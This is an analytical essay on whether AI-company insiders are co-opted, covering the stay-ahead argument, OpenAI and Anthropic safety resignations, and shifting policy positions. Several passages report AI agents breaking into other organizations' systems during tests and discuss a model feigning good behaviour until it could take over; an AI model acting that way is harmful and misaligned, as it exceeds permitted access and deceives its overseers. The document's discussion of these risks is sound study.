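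No Anthropic employee appears to have published a reply in the letter's first days. The obvious reply would be that the company has grounds for its distrust. Its founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and OpenAI's exit agreements later gave outsiders another reason for suspicion. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But Anthropic had secret agreements of its own, and its models broke into three organizations during tests. Amodei called the industry's other incidents similar but less severe, and urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. An insider who blames her employer's failures on bad luck but a rival's on bad character has probably stopped weighing the evidence evenly.

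An Anthropic researcher could check herself by writing down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn more trust. Zarkesh suggested one action that might count, OpenAI's publication of figures for how well its models predict text. These figures reveal a good deal about the strength of the models underneath its products, and companies normally guard them closely. He saw publishing them as a real peace offering, made without any promise that competitors would do the same. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might want the industry to base speed limits on this measure because it would suit the company. The researcher doesn't have to accept his reading, but if no disclosure could raise her opinion of OpenAI, her distrust isn't based on evidence.

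### What a leading company can do for safety

The best case for staying near the front starts from what would happen if Anthropic closed tomorrow. Its customers and investors would mostly go to competitors, and many of its researchers might too. Closing would delay AI development only modestly, and the world would lose whatever extra care the company takes.

Some safety research also needs powerful models. Amodei compared studying the dangers of AI on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. This is a strong reason to work with advanced models, but a weaker reason to build the most advanced one. Outside testers such as METR study other companies' systems, and a company six months behind its rivals would still have plenty to study.

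The third part of the case is that safety practices have spread from one company to others before. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can first put a lot of work into a safety measure, make it cheap, and then get others to adopt it. He compared this to solar power, which needed years of research before it could compete with coal. He helped develop responsible scaling policies in 2023, and almost all the leading companies now have something similar. Amodei said that when a recruit chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. After a few candidates had done so, he said, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice.

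The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked this method, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he suggested that candidates might praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about why people go there. His larger objection was that rivals copy the racing along with the good practices. If even the best practices fall far short of what is needed, as he believes, then spreading them does not make up for spreading the racing. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he added that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

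Other critics think a careful company makes building AI look respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried, but argued that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). This effect is plausible but very hard to measure. The copied policies are easier to see, so insiders may give them too much weight. A fair account would also have to estimate how much sooner each new model arrived because Anthropic was competing.

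### Whether the argument ever tells a company to stop

An insider who relies on this argument should be able to say when it would no longer apply. Comparing her company's risk with a rival's sets no limit on how much risk she would accept. Suppose later models are far more dangerous, and the company puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if it leads by racing and 50% if its rival leads. The comparison still favors racing, though a 40% risk should horrify everyone involved.

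The answer can change if stopping would influence other people. In the first example, suppose a public halt might persuade everyone to slow down, which would cut the risk to 10%, and that otherwise the rival leads and the risk is 20%. The company should stop if it thinks the chance of persuading everyone is above one half. With the more dangerous models, a chance above one quarter is enough, because a quarter of 10% plus three quarters of 50% is 40%. On these figures, a smaller chance of persuading others can justify a halt as the danger grows.

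Karnofsky reasoned similarly when 80,000 Hours asked him what capabilities would make Anthropic halt development and call on others to do the same. Speaking only for himself, he said no capability threshold would decide it. If he had a strong enough case that a very capable model wasn't trying to take over the world and would do more good than harm, he would see no good reason to pause. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to take part and turn to safety research.

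In the grey area between these cases, nobody is sure whether a model could take over or would want to. His decision there would depend on what a pause could achieve. He would ask policy staff, and people who knew the other companies, whether an announcement would lead to serious regulation or a wider halt, or whether competitors would dismiss it and carry on. He didn't think he could choose a test result in advance as the limit.

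This is a real stopping condition, but it is hard to satisfy. A company is most likely to find itself in the grey area because, as Karnofsky pointed out in the same interview, a model that wanted to take over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. In the grey area, the decision again depends on how people who already distrust the company's rivals judge them. The company may also put off its one dramatic announcement because people would take it more seriously if the company had a bigger lead. The officials Thomson described kept quiet about Vietnam for much the same reason.

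Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in Anthropic. But he doesn't seem to have talked himself into thinking AI is safe. In a comment apparently by him on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares he was exposed to. With the stay-ahead argument, he can hold this view and still work at a company that competes to build the most capable models.

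Amodei believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Almost no single result could trigger this condition, because a company can fail badly with one model and still think that safe AI is possible. A condition about the company's current model would be more useful. Amodei has accepted that there may need to be limits on how far Claude builds its own successors, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that he didn't say where the line should be. His company has shown that it can slow down for a while. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

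Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers a more definite rule for the China version of the argument. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He doesn't expect a slowdown in the United States alone to be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would test China's intentions before racing rather than assume he knew them. The United States would still lose some of its lead if China used the talks to catch up, and no single company could carry out the plan.

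## Safety departures from OpenAI in 2024 and later resignations

Between February and October 2024, six prominent people who worked on the dangers of highly advanced AI resigned from OpenAI, and the company dismissed a seventh. They had faced the same pressures as their colleagues from company shares, friendships and arguments about competition, some of them for years, so their departures are a partial test of how well those pressures work.

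### The seven departures

William Saunders was the first to leave, on 15 February 2024. He worked on Superalignment, a team OpenAI had created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. He gave no reason, and replied "no comment" when asked. He later compared OpenAI to the Titanic, and according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* he blamed a culture that made thorough safety testing difficult. He doesn't appear to have announced a new employer in 2024, but he campaigned on AI regulation with Daniel Kokotajlo.

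Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders, and later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of Superalignment, that same spring, reportedly for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). In June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before showing it to three outside researchers, and that sharing drafts like this was normal at the company. He also said he had earlier sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times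 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Neither document is public, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund focused on AI.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, announced their resignations on 14 May. Sutskever said he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, and in June he co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. NDTV attributes his resignation to disagreements about safety research, but his own statement doesn't mention any. Leike said three days later that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By the end of the month he had joined Anthropic to do similar work.

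John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over as scientific lead of its alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He left for Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. About six months later he moved to a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

Miles Brundage announced his resignation on 23 October after six years at OpenAI, where he was advising executives and the board on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased, and had already told the company much of what he thought it should do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, but that he didn't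 think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He still recommended working there to most people. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, suggested a more ordinary motive, that OpenAI had gradually given parts of his job to newly hired policy staff. Brundage later founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

Only three of the seven (Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike) publicly gave OpenAI's handling of safety as a reason for resigning, so lists of "safety resignations" tend to make the group look more united than it was.

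### The computing power promised to Superalignment

When OpenAI announced Superalignment, it promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and test large models. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to that. The team depended on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

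The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is right, OpenAI fell short under the first two interpretations. Under the third, it could still have caught up later, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

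Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage of computing power became worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work afterward, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win its share. This resembles formal co-optation in Selznick's sense. It doesn't look like conversion, because the team kept asking for computing power and its remaining leader resigned partly over the refusals.

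After Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about how to control future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought the change might have some merit but that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit beside the people building a model may notice problems earlier and get fixes adopted more easily. But product launches may also take up more of their time, and a separate team has a leader who can complain on its behalf.

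### Kokotajlo's count

In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated: "I think it’s just people sort of individually giving up." Goldman named several other researchers who had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

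OpenAI replied a day after the article appeared. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the statement, OpenAI didn't dispute his headcount or give its own.

The estimate still comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier on bad terms. The total depends heavily on who counts as working on AGI safety, because many other staff worked on the safety of current products. Kokotajlo also didn't say whether the 16 who remained included anyone hired that year. Some people would have left anyway, since AI researchers change jobs often. If 20% of the team normally left each year, about four of the 30 would have gone in eight months, compared with the 14 he counted. Even if his count was off by several people, the departures probably exceeded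 ordinary turnover.

OpenAI also grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by October 2024. On Kokotajlo's figures, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4% of the company to 1%. Goldman noted that some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the safety community overstated the threat to humanity. Someone who agrees with them could see the smaller team as a sensible change of priorities.

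### Exit, voice and selection

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of an organization that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. Voice is also more effective when managers believe the person complaining might leave.

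Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. His starting example was the Nigerian state railway, whose most demanding customers switched to trucks when the service deteriorated. Public money covered the losses, so its managers lost their loudest critics without having much reason to improve. An AI company with plenty of investors and applicants may be in a similar position when it loses its most worried researchers.

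He also discussed cases in which nobody can fully leave. Parents who move their child from a poor public school still live among the people it educates. Likewise, a researcher who quits OpenAI would still suffer if it built something catastrophic, so she has a reason to stay and argue, or to keep arguing from outside if she leaves. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement helped make those agreements public, and OpenAI changed them within days. He probably could not have achieved this so quickly by complaining inside the company.

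A public resignation may, however, discourage other worried researchers from applying, or make managers reluctant to hire people who might resign publicly. Keeping such people away does little harm if the company never listens to them, but if it sometimes does, the next team will be weaker.

Departures also change a team's average opinion. In a hypothetical example using Kokotajlo's headcounts, the 14 people who left put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and the 16 who stayed put it at 10%. The average for all 30 is (14 × 40% + 16 × 10%) / 30, or 24%. When the 14 leave, the average falls to 10%, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the team before and after might well conclude that OpenAI had persuaded its staff to worry less.

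This selection could lead to real conversion later. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what people at a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on their incentives. In the illustration, a recruit who puts the risk at 25% would be near the average on the old team but the most worried person on the new one. She would have to defend her estimate against everyone else and may start to doubt it.

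Some of the people who leave take their concern to other companies. If all 14 joined a rival's team of 20 people who put the risk at 20%, that team's average would rise to about 28%. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which may have made that company more cautious. But joining a rival is weaker evidence of resistance to co-optation than leaving the industry, since the new employer also offers shares, status and a reason to stay ahead.

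The resignations show that some people keep their safety concerns after several years inside an AI company. They are much weaker evidence about the 16 people who stayed, who may have been less worried from the beginning, learned something reassuring, changed their views under pressure, or decided they could do more good by remaining.

A company may still have influenced someone who leaves it. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, Brundage was concerned, because its non-profit status had been part of what attracted him. He came to accept the change after studying the details, and was reassured that so many colleagues had raised the same concern. In 2023, he was among the early signers of the letter demanding Altman's return. When he left, he wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure there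 had been some bias in his own analysis. His testimony is useful partly because he wasn't using it to attack his former employer. It suggests that an insider can move somewhat towards the company's view and still be independent enough to notice this and leave.

### Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 attracted similar headlines but had different causes. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left on 9 February after about two years. He wrote in a farewell letter, later republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons. He praised his colleagues and said he had achieved what he wanted to there. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in an organization that constantly faced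 pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to write and perhaps take a poetry degree.

Sharma had described those pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which he wanted to publish but couldn't because of his confidentiality agreement. Without those documents, an outsider can't tell whether he meant that Anthropic had released something unsafe or that working at a fast-growing company was wearing him down. He hadn't expected the letter to spread so widely.

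Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about the company's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence them in ways nobody yet understands, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. OpenAI had said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue. Her complaint was about manipulation and commercial incentives, so it isn't good evidence of what staff thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

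Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, explicitly citing the risk of extinction. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text and other data. Because this work makes models more capable, a count of departing safety staff would not include him. But he was still a safety-minded insider, since he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety.

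He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have cast doubt on his criticism of Anthropic, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI. He said that many people at OpenAI didn't grasp what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. Like Shaya Zarkesh in his later letter, he thought their distrust of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive.

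Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, and he considered its efforts sincere. He objected that pressure to race would eventually force any company to cut corners, so only government action or a coordinated slowdown would be enough. He was too new at Anthropic for his case to show much about how years there change a person, but it does show that someone can spend three years making models more capable and still conclude that the work is too dangerous.

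Two senior researchers at Anthropic kept their jobs after publicly supporting the colleague who resigned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote, speaking only for himself, that staff in more senior positions were more concerned. These statements are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic makes its researchers calm about AI, or that it silences them all. But they don't settle whether working there has made those researchers more willing to accept the risk.

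Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Researchers who leave quietly for a university, or who see the same evidence and decide to stay, get no such audience, so news coverage is a poor guide to how common resignations like his are. No comparable safety resignation appears to have made the news between his and early December 2026, although Zarkesh's letter in November explained a departure from about the same time.

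### The safety staff who stayed

Kokotajlo said in 2024 that he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some people from Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. Others who stayed at first soon left. Carroll Wainwright, an OpenAI researcher, wrote when Leike left that the company would be poorer without him, and three weeks later signed the Right to Warn letter as a former employee.

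OpenAI also broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left. Within weeks his colleague Rosie Campbell resigned because she no longer saw a place at the company for her kind of policy research. Brundage handed some of his projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", and in July he announced he was leaving after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident had caused his departure, and he planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major companies, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a report in Wired.

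In under two years, OpenAI dissolved three teams with special responsibility for its long-term mission or safety. A researcher who stayed to protect one of them would have achieved little. Fast-growing companies reorganize often, though, and researchers may be able to continue their work on another team.

She might have achieved something less visible. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Safety staff may have argued for those pauses, or public embarrassment alone may have prompted them. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter that July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, so many of those who stay are clearly not content.

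In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, Coxon asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because AI is coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit but recommended voice. It is unknown how many of Kokotajlo's 16 have tried this. Their job histories could show who still works at OpenAI, but not what they now believe or which arguments they have won.

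## Changes in the policy positions of AI company leaders

AI company leaders have stated their views in dated testimony, letters and essays, whereas outsiders don't know what most of the companies' staff believed in any given year. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Google DeepMind, were all worried about advanced AI years before ChatGPT. In May 2023 all three signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since then their companies' positions on regulation, weapons and pausing have shifted considerably, in both directions.

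A researcher who joins an AI company adapts to a place that other people shaped, whereas Altman and Amodei chose many of the colleagues, investors and goals that may now be influencing them. They also speak for their companies, so a new position may come from lawyers and lobbyists even if nobody has changed their mind. Their record is therefore better evidence of how pressure affects a company's policy than of how it affects an ordinary employee.

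| Date | Company | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Asks Congress for an agency to license the most capable models | Towards limits |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | Towards limits |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposes California's safety bill, SB 1047 | Away |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Cautiously favours SB 1047 after asking for weaker rules | Mixed |
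| February 2025 | Google | Drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Away |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Calls compulsory approval before release "disastrous" | Away |
| June to September 2025 | Anthropic | Opposes a federal ban on state AI laws and backs California's SB 53 | Towards limits |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Decides to seek investment from Gulf states | Away |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its general promise to pause alone | Away |
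| September 2026 | OpenAI | Asks for mandatory national safety rules | Towards limits |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Calls for slower progress across the industry | Towards limits |

### OpenAI on licensing and SB 1047

Altman made three proposals to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then check that it met the standards. IBM's witness at the hearing didn't think the country needed a new agency.

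Altman wanted to require licences only for future, much more powerful systems, which might take a long time to arrive. Small companies, open-source developers and individual researchers would be exempt. When a senator pressed him on which abilities should require a licence, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

Sam Altman's Senate testimony supported stricter regulation than OpenAI's lobbying had. Time magazine reported a month later that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Comparing OpenAI's later positions only with the testimony therefore overstates how much the company's positions changed.

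In 2024 OpenAI had to take a position on a specific bill, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a violation led to serious harm. The bill required no licence, so in most respects it was less strict than the regulation Altman had asked for.

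OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Wiener that repeated the company's support for federal regulation. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a clear federal framework would keep America ahead of China. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

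A single national law has advantages over fifty state laws, but Congress wasn't close to passing one, so preferring federal legislation left OpenAI with no new duties. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two former employees who had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe, complained in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it was proposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September.

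### Altman's testimony in 2025

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, another party was in power, as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). He said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules held back any of these, people would switch to better products from elsewhere. He also worried about standards that came too early, and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

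Cruz's wording invited that answer, since hardly anyone would defend heavy-handed rules. Altman told another senator that self-regulation wasn't enough, and agreed with a third that rules should depend on the level of risk. But when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether a federal standards agency needed to set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, all from technology companies, said yes.

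In 2023 Altman wanted licences for powerful future systems, and in 2025 he rejected a European-style process for the models of the day. On a generous reading, these positions could be consistent, but the future systems were getting closer. Three months before the 2025 hearing, OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. If more dangerous abilities were the reason for licensing, Altman's support for it should have grown.

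He attributed the change to learning more about how the world works, which he said had made him more afraid that regulation could go too far. As an example, he said that OpenAI often has to launch new features later in Europe, where the approval process is long. These delays hurt OpenAI as well as its users, and they don't show that the checks achieved nothing.

The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That seems the most likely explanation. Altman had told senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so a wish to protect his own shares explains little. But the company badly needed political goodwill for its data centres, and he had spent the day before the hearing at one it was building in Texas, Cruz's home state. He could have adapted his message to Washington while privately holding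 the same views as in 2023, but his testimony doesn't show whether he did.

That August, OpenAI (2025) also warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. It asked him to align California's rules with national and emerging global standards. The legislature was then considering SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

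### Anthropic's letters and the Gulf memo

Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is a useful comparison with OpenAI's, because the bill, the month and the political setting were the same. In July 2024, Anthropic had asked legislators for substantial changes. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible when bad safety plans led to a catastrophe, instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and to drop a planned new agency. Legislators accepted many of the changes. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

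Some supporters thought Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to weaken the bill. Others thought the amendments gave it a better chance of becoming law. Both could be true, since a company that bargains over a bill usually wants a version that it can tolerate and that will pass. Still, Anthropic ended up favouring a law that would have bound it, while OpenAI did not. Differences between bills may explain some of OpenAI's changes in position, but they can't explain this disagreement, because both companies were responding to the same text.

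In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. He called it too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and asked for a national transparency law instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, before Newsom signed it. Both positions put the company at odds with the Trump administration, so it was not following the political mood, which Altman seems to have done.

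Anthropic reportedly turned down Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would now seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He had wanted all the companies to refuse to build up the Gulf states' power in AI, but since they hadn't, he thought a refusal by Anthropic alone would mostly hurt Anthropic. He was still more worried about building data centres in the region than about taking passive investment from it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September.

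The memo is unusually good evidence because Amodei wrote it for colleagues, not for the public. His change of position was a case of constraint rather than conversion. He still judged the investors as harshly as before, but he thought the old policy now put the company at too great a disadvantage against its competitors. For anyone who had relied on the policy, the result was the same as if he had changed his mind about the investors.

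### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic loosened its best-known safety promise in stages. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, the company committed in advance that if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had ready, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

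The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, added a wider exception: Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause even if others did not. Anthropic would consider itself bound to delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was serious. The new version separately listed stricter safeguards that Anthropic thought the whole industry should adopt.

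The company said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. It also said that it couldn't meet some of the highest requirements by itself, such as protecting a model against the best-equipped foreign spies, and that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace.

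Anthropic could only have learned the points about testing and security by trying to keep its promise, and outside experts agree that both problems are hard. But a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous may have more reason to stop. Precommitments are useful mainly because they hold when they become hard to keep, and Anthropic rewrote this one as that time approached. The two later versions both gave more weight to what competitors were doing, as one would expect from the argument for staying ahead.

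Anthropic still resisted some pressure. In the same week that the company withdrew a limit on its own growth, Amodei refused a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on customers' use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

### Google's weapons pledge

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they reportedly got Google to agree to create an ethics board and to prohibit military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Google never publicly named the board's members. In 2018, after Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, also personally signed a pledge that year to take no part in developing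 lethal autonomous weapons.

Google removed its promise in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that supports national security. Two months later Hassabis told Time that the world had become much more dangerous and people could no longer take the success of democratic values for granted.

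Russia had invaded Ukraine since the 2018 promise, so he could point to real evidence. Google was also under commercial pressure because its competitors had moved first. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic began offering Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies that November. Both the evidence and the pressure were reasons to change position, and his explanation doesn't show which mattered more. About 200 of his staff at Google DeepMind, roughly one in twenty, had signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts.

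DeepMind's case resembles formal co-optation in Selznick's sense, because after the sale its founders depended on Google to honor conditions they couldn't enforce themselves. Hassabis may have come to agree with Google about weapons, or he may have defended a decision he couldn't have stopped.

### The turn towards caution in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began asking for tighter limits in June 2026. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework built on the states' frontier safety laws, less than a year after the company had warned that state laws might become a patchwork. A day later, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI preferred to leave such decisions to democratic governments. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei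 compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The next month OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. One expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's motive. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to the recent incidents, but Lehane put more weight on early signs that AI was speeding up AI research.

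Lehane announced support for four California bills, and said OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of them before but had reconsidered after the recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI was backing concrete rules, but most of the new duties would fall on others. One bill sets up a way to approve independent assessors, another regulates AI auditors, and a third makes companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, would clearly burden OpenAI's own products. Lehane also wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, but he didn't endorse any by name.

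Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it hurts smaller competitors more than it hurts them. Lehane's proposal would exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier, which makes that motive less likely here. The proposal would still give OpenAI a say in the rules for its closest rivals, and a company that expects regulation anyway has a good reason to help write it.

OpenAI hadn't fully returned to its 2023 position. Lehane didn't ask for licences or for government approval before release. A week earlier, Altman had called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but that review was voluntary.

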